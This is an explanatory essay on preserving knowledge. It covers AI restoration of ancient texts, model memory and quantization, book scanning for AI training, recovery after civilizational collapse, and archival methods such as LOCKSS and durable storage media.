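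Far more cuneiform tablets survive than specialists have been able to study. In 2021 Koren Lazar and colleagues trained a model to fill gaps in texts written in Akkadian, the language of Babylonia and Assyria. The right answer was among its top five suggestions 89% of the time. Translation is harder. A 2023 system by Gai Gutherz and colleagues scored about 37 out of 100 on a standard measure of how closely a translation matches a human one. It did best on short sentences, and sometimes produced fluent English that had nothing to do with the tablet.

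Software has also helped scholars match broken pieces of the same work. In 2025 Enrique Jiménez, in Munich, and Anmar Fadhil, in Baghdad, published a hymn of about 250 lines in praise of Babylon. An AI-supported database had helped them find 30 more manuscripts of it. Babylonian schoolchildren copied the hymn, but modern scholars hadn't known it existed. The text had survived on clay, but scholars had to recognise which fragments belonged together.

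Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers, became a test of how well AI can learn from a small record. In 2024 Google gave its Gemini 1.5 model a grammar, a word list and about 400 translated sentences. The model translated English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials, but did less well from Kalamang into English. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that almost all the benefit of such a grammar book came from its translated examples, which a linguist first had to collect from speakers, and very little from its explanations.

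### How a guess becomes evidence

Historians who used Ithaca still got 28% of the gaps wrong. If an inscription had ten gaps of the same difficulty, and success in one didn't affect the others, they would restore all ten correctly only about 4% of the time.

A wrong restoration can be hard to spot when it makes sense. *Text Restoration of Ancient Documents with Language Models* (Zhang, Caraffa and colleagues, 2026) tested several models on medieval legal documents from Bologna. An expert judged that 13% to 24% of the restorations that didn't match the original were plausible. The researchers concluded that this work can't be fully automated.

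The models restore legal formulas better than the details that distinguish each document, which historians usually want to know. Jason Colavito, a writer who tried Aeneas informally, found that it restored common words but missed names and numbers, according to Ryan Whalen at The Debrief, a science news site. A model can also favour the kind of text most common in its training data. Specialists who tested *Apollo Restore* (2026), a language model for Greek, judged 11 of its 15 restorations correct or plausible, but two of the specialists noticed wording more typical of papyri than of inscriptions. In one case, the model interpreted a damaged word as bedding in a text about street paving.

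Scholars have long had ways to mark their guesses. Under conventions that papyrologists agreed on at Leiden in 1931, square brackets enclose lost letters that an editor has supplied, and a dot under a letter marks an uncertain reading. Editors print the author's name in PHerc. 139 as the Greek equivalent of "Phi[lod]emus", which shows that three of its letters are missing from the scroll. Editors of works with several manuscripts also add an *apparatus criticus*, notes listing the different readings and where each comes from, as Works in Progress' *Doom scrolling* (2024) explains.

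These marks help only if people pay attention to them. In 1989 the ancient historian Ernst Badian criticised colleagues for building arguments on words an editor had supplied, a practice he called "history from square brackets".

AI makes this mistake easier to repeat. To get more training text, Assael's team kept the words that editors had supplied in brackets, so Ithaca learned from old guesses as well as from surviving letters. Suppose an editor guessed in 1900 that a broken decree mentioned an alliance. A model trained on that edition may suggest "alliance" for the same gap, and a historian may take this as independent support, although the model is repeating the 1900 guess. If the historian publishes the restoration and somebody copies it into a database without the brackets, the next model trained on that database will learn the guess as surviving text.

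Cullhed and Thörn Cleland offer a partial solution. They released ten versions of their model, each trained without a different tenth of their collection of Greek literature. For any passage in the collection, a scholar can choose a version that wasn't trained on it and so can't be repeating an editor's guess about it. The model may still have learned editors' habits from other texts. Square brackets don't show whether a person or a machine proposed the letters inside them, so editors who use AI need to record this in their notes.

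### How much can a model store?

To measure what a model has stored, researchers need text whose contents they know exactly. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li created biographies of fictional people, with randomly chosen birthplaces, universities and employers. Since the facts were random, a model could get them right more often than chance only by storing them.

Stored knowledge can be measured in bits. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question where both answers are equally likely. A date of birth in these biographies can fall in any of 12 months, on any of 28 days and in any of 200 years, which makes 67,200 possible dates, or about 16 bits. In 2024 Allen-Zhu and Li reported that their models could store about 2 bits per parameter when each fact was shown about 1,000 times in training, but only about half as much when each was shown 100 times.

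A model small enough for a good laptop might have 8 billion parameters. At 2 bits each, its capacity is:

8 billion × 2 = 16 billion bits, or 2 gigabytes

English Wikipedia has roughly 7 million articles. If the model stored nothing else, it would have about 2,300 bits per article, enough for about 140 facts the size of a date of birth. That could well cover the main facts in most articles.

The encyclopedia's articles contain about 5 billion words, which take up around 30 gigabytes as plain text and roughly 8 gigabytes after ordinary lossless compression. The model's file is also about 8 gigabytes if each parameter takes 8 bits. The model therefore saves almost no space compared with the compressed text, and it can't hold the articles' exact wording.

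A real model also has to divide its capacity among everything else in its training text, and, as with medieval romances, a few popular works take up much of the space. In 2025 A. Feder Cooper and colleagues tested how much of various books a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta could reproduce. For 42% of the first *Harry Potter* novel, the model had at least an even chance of producing the next 50 tokens word for word. For *Sandman Slim*, a less famous fantasy novel, the figure was 0.13%.

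### Knowledge lost in smaller files

People often shrink a model by storing each parameter less precisely. Full-precision models usually use 16 bits per parameter. The most extreme common format, ternary, allows only the values −1, 0 and 1.

In *Linger and Lose*, Paudel and Sheshappanavar (2026) tested how this affects stored facts. They trained small models on invented biographies like Allen-Zhu and Li's, and compared each low-precision model with a full-precision one of the same size. The table shows how much of the full-precision model's measured knowledge each low-precision model kept.

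| Precision | 2.5 million parameters | 10 million | 25 million | 50 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | 98% | 94% | 93% | 75% |
| 4 bits | 89% | 69% | 58% | 32% |
| 3 bits | 66% | 47% | 32% | 50% |
| Ternary | 36% | 24% | 9% | 6% |

Developers usually judge a smaller file by how well the model predicts text, but most of the damage may not show up in that test. At 25 million parameters, the ternary model had less than a tenth of the measured knowledge, but its perplexity was only 1.6 times as high. At 50 million, its perplexity was 2.9 times as high, which made the damage easier to notice.

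The 6% is easy to misread, however. Late in training, the ternary models seemed to lose most of the many facts they had learned, but the researchers found that the 25-million-parameter models still held almost all of them. Those models had become confidently wrong about people's birth months, which even the full-precision models had never learned, and confident errors sharply lower the knowledge score.

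A different training schedule prevented this collapse, and the ternary models then kept about a quarter of the full-precision models' knowledge. That is therefore a better estimate of how much knowledge the format preserves, but it applies to models given more facts than they could hold. With fewer facts to learn, the ternary model with 50 million parameters kept 78%.

A useful offline model would be more than a hundred times larger than any of these, so the percentages may not carry over. But people usually shrink a model after training it, and the experiment's results were worse for that approach. The methods tested left no measurable knowledge below 4 bits. Anyone choosing a file to keep would be safer picking an 8-bit version and testing it on rare facts as well as fluent writing.

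### Could offline models serve as a reserve?

Downloadable models have a great advantage over most manuscripts because so many identical copies exist. People around the world have downloaded the popular ones millions of times, so no single fire, company failure or court order could remove every copy.

A model can also answer questions in ordinary words. Someone with an infected wound and no medical training might not know which page of a medical textbook to open. A model can work out what the person is asking, explain unfamiliar terms and translate the answer. This helps meet the need for "someone able to read it". The Archimedes manuscript was not useful for centuries because it lacked such a reader.

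The main objection to using a model as a store of knowledge is that models invent facts. In August 2025 OpenAI released a model that can run on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI reported that on a test of short factual questions, the model got 6.7% right and 91.4% wrong, and declined to answer the rest. The test's designers chose questions that AI models found hard, and newer small models may do better. Still, a reader with no other source couldn't have told the right answers from the wrong ones. Models are much more reliable on basic subjects that thousands of books cover, but those books would also be the easiest to find.

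A model also keeps no record of its sources. Training blends many documents into the same numbers, so nobody can trace a statement back to a page and judge whether its author was in a position to know. A model can also state a guess as confidently as a well-established fact, whereas editors of papyri use brackets and dots to show which letters are guesses.

A model needs a working computer, whereas a printed book needs only daylight and a literate reader. A laptop running a small model draws perhaps 50 watts, which a solar panel can supply. Replacing the chips is harder, because most computers fail within a decade or two and only a few factories in the world can make advanced chips. Without them, the model's file would be as unreadable as cuneiform was after its last reader died, and the disk holding it won't last as long as clay.

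Most of these objections are weaker if the model comes with a library. A disk with room for the model also has room for the text of an encyclopedia and thousands of textbooks. The model can search these files and show the passage its answer comes from, so the reader can check it. If the model stops working, a much simpler and older computer can still display the text, so the library is the better choice if only one can be kept.

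### What happens to scanned books

AI companies' demand for text has led to a great deal of scanning, and whether the paper survives depends on who does the scanning. The American judge William Alsup described one example in a June 2025 ruling on a copyright case that authors had brought against Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. In 2024 the company hired a former manager from Google's book-scanning project to obtain "all the books in the world". It spent many millions of dollars on millions of printed books, many of them second-hand. Its contractors cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and threw the paper away.

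Alsup found this scanning lawful, partly because each digital file replaced a copy Anthropic had bought and the company didn't share the files with anyone else. This reasoning gives companies a motive to destroy the paper books, since a company that kept both would have two copies after paying for one. Alsup did not excuse Anthropic for downloading more than seven million books from pirate sites, and the company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle that part of the case.

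The destruction probably did little harm to the record if thousands of other copies of the books exist, but the ruling doesn't list the titles. If a local history had only five copies left, destroying one would remove a fifth of them. Readers couldn't use the scan instead, because it is in a private collection closed to them. Printed editions also sometimes made manuscripts expendable, but printers sold those editions to the public.

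American libraries have already lost information by replacing originals with copies. From the 1950s onward, many of them microfilmed their bound newspapers and discarded the paper. The writer Nicholson Baker later found that some of the film was illegible or missing issues, and that black-and-white film had lost the colour of illustrated supplements. By then few paper sets remained. In 1999 he bought thousands of volumes that the British Library was selling, and they are now at Duke University.

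Keeping the original lets people try to read it again with better equipment. Scholars could reread the Archimedes Palimpsest because the parchment still existed, and the new scan of PHerc. Paris 4 was able to confirm the earlier reading because nobody had cut the scroll open.

Scanning for AI doesn't have to destroy books. In 2004 Google began photographing library books without taking them apart and returning them to the shelves. In 2025, with funding from Microsoft and OpenAI, Harvard released the text of 983,004 public-domain volumes from that project for anyone to use in AI research. The Internet Archive also scans books without cutting them, and since 2011 it has stored paper copies in a warehouse in Richmond, California, so that people can check a doubtful scan against the page.

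## How much would preserved knowledge help a society recover from collapse?

Stored books could save the survivors of a global catastrophe centuries of rediscovery, but probably only once the survivors had enough food, people and peace to use them. Nobody has a reliable estimate of the time saved. The most valuable knowledge to keep would be ideas that are hard to discover but easy to use, such as the fact that germs cause disease. Past societies that recovered from collapse often learned from neighbours that hadn't collapsed, but a global catastrophe might leave no such neighbours.

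Philosophers who care about the very long term have a special interest in recovery. 80,000 Hours' *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* explains Derek Parfit's argument that human extinction would be much worse than a disaster that killed 99% of people, because extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing. The surviving 1% could eventually rebuild, but if they never did, the outcome might be nearly as bad as extinction. According to *modelling the odds of recovery from civilizational collapse*, views about the likelihood of recovery already affect how people spend large sums of money. Someone who thinks recovery is very likely may prefer to fund work to prevent extinction.

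*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) defines collapse as a large and persistent decline in the capacities that sustain today's global civilization, and notes that people could recover without rebuilding the same institutions. Most of the debate about recovery is over whether, and how soon, people would get back to an industrial economy.

### The case for books

Lewis Dartnell, a British astrobiologist, wrote *The Knowledge* (2014) as a guide to restarting civilization from scratch. He told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that a few well-chosen facts could spare survivors hundreds of years of "fumbling around in the dark". The Romans, for example, could have built a microscope if somebody had told them how. The philosopher William MacAskill is also optimistic. In *What We Owe the Future*, he puts the chance of recovery at roughly 95% with easily accessible coal and 90% without it.

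The case for books depends on the assumptions that enough of them would survive, that people could learn what they needed from them, and that ignorance would otherwise be a major obstacle.

The safest assumption is that books would survive. In a draft on recovery written in 2019 and 2020, Luisa Rodriguez counted 2.6 million libraries worldwide, about 700,000 of them in countries with neither nuclear weapons nor nuclear-armed allies. Using a stricter list of countries and incomplete data, MacAskill counts at least 230,000 in his endnotes. Fire and damp would ruin many of the books, but Rodriguez counted 80,000 libraries in countries with very dry regions, where paper could last for centuries.

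It is less certain that people could learn enough from the books. Rodriguez is troubled that Europeans stopped building in concrete even though the Pantheon was still standing, but she argues that we have books, which the Romans hadn't mastered. However, medieval builders had Vitruvius's recipe for concrete and made little use of it, so the example is evidence against her argument.

Dartnell thinks ordinary libraries are badly organised for a restart. Their books explain how an advanced industry works today, but not how to get there from nothing. He wants a manual that teaches readers step by step, with different starting points depending on how much they have lost. His own book has only 300 pages and leaves out mathematics, apart from a footnote. While researching it, he downloaded about 10 gigabytes of material on simple technology, and found 80% of it useless and 5% "absolute gold dust".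 Survivors could use an offline AI model to find the useful material for as long as their computers lasted.

Medieval China is a good test of whether knowledge is enough for a society to industrialise. Under the Northern Song dynasty (960–1127), China had printing, blast furnaces, the magnetic compass and water-powered textile machinery, but it did not have an industrial revolution. Some scholars blame bad luck, while others think an industrial revolution also requires abundant natural resources, or institutions and a culture that reward invention. If it does require either of these, survivors with a complete engineering library could still fail to industrialise. They would have one great advantage over Song engineers, though, because they would know that steam engines and electric generators are possible.

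### Rodriguez's estimate

Rodriguez tried to estimate how much faster a second industrial revolution would be than the first. Her figures are guesses, but they make the argument easier to check.

| Factor | Speed compared with the first time |
|---|---|
| Knowledge in books | 1.1 to 2 times |
| Faster population growth | 1.1 to 3 times |
| Surviving institutions, norms and values | 5 to 10 times |
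| Scarcer natural resources, but leftover goods and materials | 0.5 to 1.5 times |
| Distrust of technology | 0.9 to 1 times |
| All together | about 3 to 90 times |

(She writes that she added the factors, but the total comes from multiplying them.)

She expects survivors to be farming again within years if the climate allows it. Getting from farming to industry took roughly 10,000 years the first time, so her speed-up factors imply a recovery time of 100 to 3,700 years. If the first industrial revolution came early by rare luck and would normally take 90,000 years, recovery would take 1,000 to 33,000 years.

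In this estimate, books at most double the speed of recovery, while institutions multiply it by at least five. Without the institutions, recovery would be between half as fast and nine times as fast as the first time. These figures don't show that books matter less than institutions, because books also contribute to other rows of the table. Rodriguez expects the population to grow quickly partly because people would relearn farming and medicine from books. She also defends her high figure for institutions by imagining how much faster medieval people would have advanced with the scientific method, an idea that people can write down.

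Rodriguez then asks whether people would die out before they recovered. If a natural disaster would wipe out humanity after 870,000 years on average, and recovery takes 30,000 years on average, the chance that recovery comes first is:

870,000 / (870,000 + 30,000) ≈ 97%

She bases the 870,000 years on how long the genus *Homo* has survived. If she uses only our own species' shorter history, the average could be as low as 14,000 years, and the same calculation gives 32%. In both versions, people are certain to recover if they live long enough. This leaves out the possibility that they stay poor permanently, which is a large part of the debate.

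The optimists also aren't independent of one another. Dartnell supervised Rodriguez's research, MacAskill advised on it, and Rodriguez and Dartnell both contributed to MacAskill's book. Rodriguez posted her draft more than two years after writing it, with a warning that parts were probably wrong. By then she was more pessimistic, mainly because extreme climate change could make farming much harder for a very long time.

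### What else could hold survivors back?

Kemp, who argued that ordinary Romans became healthier after the empire fell, is much more worried about a modern collapse. He writes in Aeon that hunter-gatherers may have known how to live off the land, but people in industrial societies don't even know how a zip works. Groups and institutions now hold much of our knowledge, so survivors might each have a small piece that is useless without the others. They would also be more dependent on the failed infrastructure than survivors of past collapses were, and would face far more dangerous weapons.

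His point about lost skills applies better to industry than to survival. Rodriguez estimated in 2020 that 1 to 2 billion people were subsistence farmers. Even if half the world's population died, she expects more than 50 million people would still have the skills and supplies to grow their own food. A general manual would be a poor substitute for their local knowledge. In the 1840s, the men of the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they couldn't hunt as the local Inuit did.

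Fuel is another possible obstacle. *Fruit picking as an existential risk* raises the concern that each civilization uses up the most accessible resources, which makes the next restart harder. This isn't yet a serious problem for coal. By MacAskill's figures, coal near the surface still holds about 7,800 exajoules of energy, slightly more than the 7,400 that the world got from all fossil fuels between 1800 and 1980. Survivors far from a coalfield could use charcoal, as some Brazilian steelmakers do today. Oil would be much harder to get, but metal would be easier, because people could melt down scrap from the ruins of cities.

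Some industries also need trade or specialised tools. Rubber grows only in the tropics. Early toolmakers took 200 to 300 years to perfect a precise metal screw. A machinist who salvaged one from an old lathe could use it to cut many more, so it would be more useful than written instructions for making one.

These obstacles are better evidence that recovery would be slow than that it would never happen. Haydn Belfield, who wrote the chapter on recovery in *How Worlds Collapse* (2023), also examines the problem of fuel. He nevertheless wrote, in a comment on Happier World's *What If 99% of Humanity Vanished?*, that collapse is unlikely to be permanent or to lead to extinction.

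### How Greece and western Europe recovered

After about four centuries without writing, Greeks regained it around 800 BC by adapting the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a trading people from the coast of what is now Lebanon who had never stopped writing. Old Greek texts played no part in the recovery. Thousands of tablets in the earlier script, Linear B, lay in the ruins of the palaces, but nobody could have read them. The alphabet was much easier to learn because it had about two dozen letters, while Linear B had nearly ninety signs for syllables. Greeks soon used the alphabet to write poetry, which no known Linear B tablet contains.

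Preserved books mattered much more in western Europe, but only once people had a use for them. Justinian's *Digest* of Roman law had hardly any readers there for about five hundred years. In the late eleventh century, as towns and trade grew and rulers wanted trained officials, teachers in Bologna began to lecture on it. A century later, students were coming to Bologna from all over Europe. The *Digest* gave teachers a sophisticated body of law they didn't have to invent, though it hadn't created the demand for lawyers.

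Western scholars relied heavily on outsiders for science and medicine. The political scientist Ahmet Kuru, quoted in MacAskill's endnotes, writes that the largest libraries in Muslim societies between the eighth and twelfth centuries had hundreds of thousands of books, while the largest in western Europe had fewer than a thousand. In the twelfth century, Gerard of Cremona travelled from Italy to Toledo to find Ptolemy's *Almagest*, learned Arabic and translated about 70 works. Western astronomers could then use Ptolemy's models without repeating the centuries of observations behind them.

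Books probably did little to start western Europe's recovery, but they sped it up a great deal. It is hard to say how much, because the population and the economy were growing at the same time.

### Which knowledge would be worth most?

Dartnell's first choice is germ theory, together with instructions for making a microscope. People could save many lives just by boiling water, washing their hands and keeping latrines away from wells, but for most of history they didn't know why they should. The table compares germ theory with other discoveries.

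| Knowledge | When people first worked it out | What survivors would need to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Germ theory | 1860s–1880s | Soap, fire and latrines |
| Electric generator | 1831 | Magnets, copper wire and a windmill or water wheel |
| Oral rehydration for diarrhoea | 1960s | Sugar, salt and clean water |
| Penicillin | 1928–1940s | A common mould and the skill to extract and purify the drug |
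| Silicon solar cells | 1954 | Extremely pure silicon and the industry to make it |

Germ theory and oral rehydration would help most, because people discovered them late but could have used them thousands of years earlier. Solar cells would be hard to make because they need silicon about as pure as computer chips do. Survivors who wanted solar power would do better to use mirrors to boil water and drive a steam turbine.

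A useful idea should also be easy to check. British doctors lost faith in citrus as a cure for scurvy partly because they had no quick way to test it. With a microscope, people can see for themselves that dirty water contains living things, although they would need more tests to show that some of them cause disease.

Readers must also be able to understand the instructions that survive. A common home recipe for oral rehydration calls for six level teaspoons of sugar and half a teaspoon of salt in a litre of clean water. Too much salt can be dangerous, so readers who no longer knew the size of a teaspoon or a litre could do harm. The builders of the *Olympias* were similarly unsure of the length of the ancient cubit. A manual could avoid this problem by printing a ruler and defining its other measures from it.

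Nobody has tested a recovery manual on a whole society. Dartnell made glass in a weekend from sand, seashells and soda ash, and in the 1980s a machinist built a metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap. These projects show that individual steps can work for people who grew up with modern schooling. The Future Fund, a charity, wanted to pay for recovery drills, in which people would rebuild important technologies with only the tools and knowledge survivors would have. But it closed in November 2022, when FTX, the cryptocurrency company behind it, failed. Even a good drill would be much smaller and shorter than a realistic one, which Dartnell thinks would need thousands of people and take decades.

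*Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2026) models civilizations that collapse and recover, and recommends "recovery kits" of essential knowledge to help them keep more of what they had. The model assumes that preserving knowledge has this effect, so its results aren't evidence that a kit would work.

### Would a global collapse be different?

Regional collapses are a poor guide to a global one, mainly because people outside the region could help it recover. Greeks got their alphabet from Phoenicians, and Western scholars got much of their science from Arabic and Greek books that others had kept. Hiroshima had more people in 1955 than before the atomic bomb, but the rest of Japan could send food, materials and engineers.

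Past societies also didn't have to recover from the loss of an industrial economy. MacAskill accepts that growing from a small population is different from crashing to one. He was healthy at 20 kilograms when he was six, but he would die if his weight fell to that now. Some people already lived in cities around 2500 BC, when the world had only about 80 million inhabitants, 1% of today's number, but that doesn't show that a society could recover after crashing to that size.

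A global catastrophe probably wouldn't affect every region equally. Australia produces about six times as many food calories as its people eat, and New Zealand about four times, so both might feed themselves through several bad harvests. If their schools, workshops and libraries kept running, they could teach survivors elsewhere, as the Phoenicians taught the Greeks. But both countries import most of their computers and many of their medicines and machines, so they too might have to relearn how to make them.

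## Which preservation measures does the evidence support?

The evidence is strongest for keeping several independently held copies of a record, checking them regularly and replacing any that are damaged. Etched metal or glass could help when nobody is left to check the copies, but its expected lifetime is an estimate. Skills last best when people practise them on a schedule. For AI, experiments support keeping the original human text, while source labels and citations have worked less well in practice than their designers hoped. The evidence for legal deposit, which requires publishers to give copies to libraries, is mainly historical.

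### Many copies in independent hands

Suppose five libraries each own a copy of a work, and each copy has a 20% chance of being lost within a century. If the losses are independent, the chance that all five copies are lost is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%.

Now add a 5% chance of an event that destroys every copy, such as an order from a government that controls all five libraries. The chance of losing the work becomes:

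0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2⁵ ≈ 5.03%

The table shows how much it helps to make more copies or to move some out of reach of the event.

| Total copies | Copies the event can reach | Chance of losing the work |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0.03% |
| 5 | 5 | 5.03% |
| 10 | 10 | 5.00% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.03% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.23% |

Adding five copies that face the same danger barely reduces the risk of loss, but moving one existing copy to safety reduces it by about four fifths.

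LOCKSS, short for "Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe", applies this principle to online journals. Victoria Reich and David Rosenthal started it at Stanford in 1998, when libraries were beginning to rent access to journals instead of buying them on paper. If a publisher closed or a library stopped paying, readers could lose even the old issues. Each participating library runs its own computer, which stores the journals the library subscribes to and supplies its copy if the publisher's version goes offline.

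The computers also check one another's copies. *Attrition Defenses for a Peer-to-Peer Digital Preservation System* describes how this works:

1. About every three months, one library's computer contacts a random sample of the others that hold the same material, usually a year's issues of a journal.
2. It sends each of them a new random number. Each computer combines the number with its own copy to calculate a short code. An old code won't match the new number, so a computer that has lost the file can't hide the loss.
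3. If nearly all the codes agree with the first library's copy, that copy is probably sound. If about 80% disagree, the computer replaces the copy with one from a library that disagreed.
4. If the result is unclear, the computer changes nothing and alerts a person.

LOCKSS's *Frequently Asked Questions* recommends keeping at least four copies. If there are only two and they differ, nobody can tell which is damaged. With three, the damaged copy can be identified by comparing it with the other two, and a fourth allows for one being offline.

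LOCKSS has no master list of correct codes for an attacker to alter, and it repairs files slowly on purpose. Its *Preservation Principles* warns that a system that repairs files quickly can also replace good copies with bad ones quickly. Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues (2003) simulated attacks lasting decades in *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting*. In their simulations, even an attacker who controlled a third of the computers could raise a reader's chance of getting a damaged copy by at most 3.5 percentage points.

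### Checking and repairing copies

Digital damage often gives no warning, so a library may not discover it until every copy is bad. In *A Fresh Look at the Reliability of Long-term Digital Storage*, Baker, Shah and colleagues calculated the risk of losing data within 50 years when two copies are kept on hard drives. The risk was 79% if nobody looked for hidden damage and 0.8% if the copies were checked three times a year. With the same checks, it rose to 7.8% when they assumed that the copies shared some weakness, so that a second failure tended to follow the first ten times sooner.

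They also worked out roughly how much each additional copy helps. It multiplies the average time before all the copies are lost by:

*k* × *M* / *R*

*M* is the average time before a copy fails, *R* is the time needed to repair it, and *k* measures how independent the copies are, from 1 for fully independent down toward 0. If a copy fails every ten years on average and repairs take five weeks, *M* / *R* is about 100. An extra copy then makes the data last about 100 times longer if *k* is 1, but adds nothing if *k* is 0.01.

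Altman and Landau (2019), in *Selecting efficient and reliable preservation strategies*, ran hundreds of thousands of simulations that included failing institutions, recessions and wars. Three copies checked yearly did better than five that nobody checked. Five copies checked yearly were enough for a century if unreliable disks were the only threat. When a single event could remove two or three institutions at once, libraries needed seven or eight copies and had to check weekly that each institution still had the collection. That check takes little effort because requesting a few documents is enough.

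These results are better for comparing strategies than for choosing an exact number of copies. Rosenthal (2010) wrote that his own advice to keep about seven LOCKSS copies came from experience, not data. He thinks looking for a data-based number is futile because so many failures are connected.

LOCKSS technology has already rescued some journals. *Heterocycles*, a chemistry journal founded in 1973, stopped publishing in 2023 and disappeared from its publisher's website. CLOCKSS, an archive run by libraries and publishers, had all 106 volumes. In June 2024 the University of Edinburgh and Stanford put them online for everyone, according to Rosenthal's *Paul Evan Peters Award Lecture* (2025), given with Reich. By March 2026, CLOCKSS's *Title List* (2026) had 81 titles from 21 publishers.

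Preservation networks can keep only the issues they receive. When a Swiss medical publisher closed in 2024, CLOCKSS reopened six of its journals but had only some of the issues, so it asked libraries for printed copies of the others to scan. Many small journals never join a preservation network. In 2019, fewer than a third of the 14,068 journals in the main directory of open-access journals took part in a preservation scheme.

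The copies in LOCKSS are also less independent than its founders intended. They hoped several groups would write their own versions of the software, but Stanford did nearly all the programming, so one flaw could affect every library. Regular checks don't guarantee that a network is following its own policies either. Altman, Crabtree and colleagues examined three real networks in *Why Preservation Networks Need Collection Auditing*. Most collections had the copies they were supposed to have, but the networks couldn't show that they had followed their policies.

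### Rare works first

A second copy protects a work much more than a sixth does. If each copy has an independent 20% chance of being lost, a second copy cuts the risk of losing the work from 20% to 4%, while a sixth cuts it from 0.032% to 0.0064%. The second copy therefore prevents 625 times as much expected loss.

People usually copy works that are already popular, which makes the number of copies per work less even. Copying rare works first does the opposite. The support for it comes from this arithmetic and from history, including the rescue of otherwise lost works from the Yongle Encyclopedia. Nobody has run a long trial comparing it with other policies.

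The main difficulty is finding out what is rare. A library may not know that its copy is the only one, and field notes and recordings are often uncatalogued. In 2018 a fire at Brazil's National Museum destroyed recordings of indigenous languages, including some that nobody speaks any more. Local experts could help institutions list rare items before an accident, and copying them would cost far less than trying to replace them.

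### Recopying on a schedule

Regular recopying protects against decaying media and obsolete formats, and the survival of MGM's silent films is good historical evidence that it works. Digital archives need to recopy more often than film archives do. Altman and Landau assume that owners replace their drives before the risk of failure rises, typically after three to five years.

For file formats, they suggest keeping several independent programs that can open each format and testing them every year on sample files, so that archivists can convert the files while some of the programs still work. This sensibly extends their results on storage, but they had little evidence about how quickly such programs fail.

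More expensive equipment is a poor substitute for more copies. Baker and colleagues compared two hard drives, one of which cost 14 times as much per byte as the other. They expected the expensive drive to produce about six permanent errors over five years of light use, and the cheap one about eight.

Recopying stops when funding runs out. A book can survive a few decades unattended on a shelf, but a hard drive may not.

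### Media that could survive neglect

Clay tablets lasted through centuries in which nobody copied, checked or read them. Several modern media are supposed to do the same.

| Medium | Capacity | Expected lifetime | What a finder would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film in the Arctic World Archive | About 113 gigabytes a reel | 750 years at 21 °C, longer in the cold | A magnifier for the instructions, then a camera and computer for the data |
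| Rosetta Disk | About 13,000 pages on a disc under 8 cm wide | 2,000 to 10,000 years | A microscope and knowledge of one of its languages |
| Microsoft's glass | 4.8 terabytes a plate, or about 2 in a cheaper glass | More than 10,000 years | A special microscope, a computer and the decoding method |
| Synthetic DNA | Up to 60 petabytes a litre | From 50 years to 20,000, depending on how it is stored | A DNA sequencer, a computer and the decoding method |

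The Arctic World Archive is in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, a group of Norwegian islands. The BBC's *Visit the Arctic vault holding back-ups of great works* explains that customers pay to store data there on film. In 2020 GitHub, a website where programmers share code, deposited 21 terabytes of data there on 186 reels of film. The film can also hold text that people can read, so it can include instructions for building a device to read the data.

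The 750-year figure comes from accelerated ageing tests, according to ITPro's *Deep-freeze data that will last 1,000 years*. In such tests, researchers usually heat a material to speed up its decay, then calculate how long it would last at normal temperatures. The mine is at about −4 °C, which should slow the decay. But Skogan, Bøifot and colleagues (2022) note in *Characterization of the chemical, biological and radiological environment in the Arctic World Archive* that little is known about how conditions in a mine affect the stored materials. Permafrost can also thaw. In 2016 water got into the entrance tunnel of the nearby Global Seed Vault, though it didn't reach the seeds.

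The Rosetta Disk, made by the Long Now Foundation in California, is the easiest of the four to read. It is a nickel disc etched with tiny images of pages documenting more than 1,500 languages, though it has far too little room for a library. Text around the edge starts large enough to read with the naked eye and gets smaller, so the finder can tell there is more to magnify. The disc includes the same passages in many languages, so somebody who knew one could begin to work out others, as Champollion did with the Rosetta Stone.

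Microsoft's system uses very short laser pulses to make marks inside glass. The latest results appeared in *Nature* in February 2026. *Laser writing in glass for dense, fast and efficient archival data storage* reports that a plate 12 centimetres square and 2 millimetres thick can hold 4.8 terabytes in 301 layers. Filling one plate at the top speed of 65.9 megabits a second would take nearly a week.

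Heating tests suggest that the marks in the glass could remain readable for 10,000 years even at 290 °C, but *Glass offers a clear method for long-term data storage* (Nature Asia, 2026) notes that this estimate leaves out mechanical stress and chemical corrosion. The tests also used the cheaper glass, not the kind with the record capacity. *Project Silica* (Black, 2026) says that Microsoft finished the research in 2025 and that a commercial product now depends on the laser.

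DNA can hold far more in the same space. The order of the molecule's four chemical units encodes the data, and the machines biologists use to read genes can recover it. Live Science's *This new DNA storage system can fit 10 billion songs* describes a product that keeps the DNA as a dry powder in steel capsules. But storing a megabyte in DNA costs more than 2.5 million times as much as storing it on magnetic tape, according to Blocks and Files' *DNA Data Storage*.

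Estimates of how long stored DNA lasts vary widely. heise online's *Long-term archiving* reports one company's target of 50 to 150 years, while Live Science's *New DNA cassette tape can store up to 1.5 million times more* gives 20,000 years for a frozen tape. Scientists have recovered DNA about two million years old from Greenland, but those fragments didn't have to preserve an exact file. Landsman's *DNA Stability Evaluation Method for DNA Data Storage Containment Systems* (2025) explains that buyers can't fairly compare containers until the industry agrees on standard ageing tests.

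Rosenthal calls the search for nearly immortal media a distraction. Even a perfect medium can be stolen, burned or destroyed by an insider, so an archive still needs several copies. Most of the cost comes from the building, machines and staff rather than the medium. He is right about institutions that are still working, but LOCKSS depends on electricity, spare parts and people, and a severe collapse could remove all three. Richard Black, who led Microsoft's research, told Physics World that archives need media that can survive "benign neglect".

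Libraries could therefore keep most of their collections on ordinary disks and put a much smaller reserve on durable media. The reserve should begin with something people can read without a computer. Someone who found a glass plate without instructions for decoding it would be worse off than scholars of Linear A, who can at least see the signs they cannot read.

### Keeping skills in practice

At Ise Jingu, Japan's most revered Shinto shrine, people preserve building skills by using them. About every twenty years, workers build new versions of the shrine's wooden buildings and take the old ones down. The 63rd rebuilding began in 2025 and will end in 2033. It will cost $390 million and include 125 buildings and more than 1,500 garments and other ritual objects, according to the Associated Press (2025).

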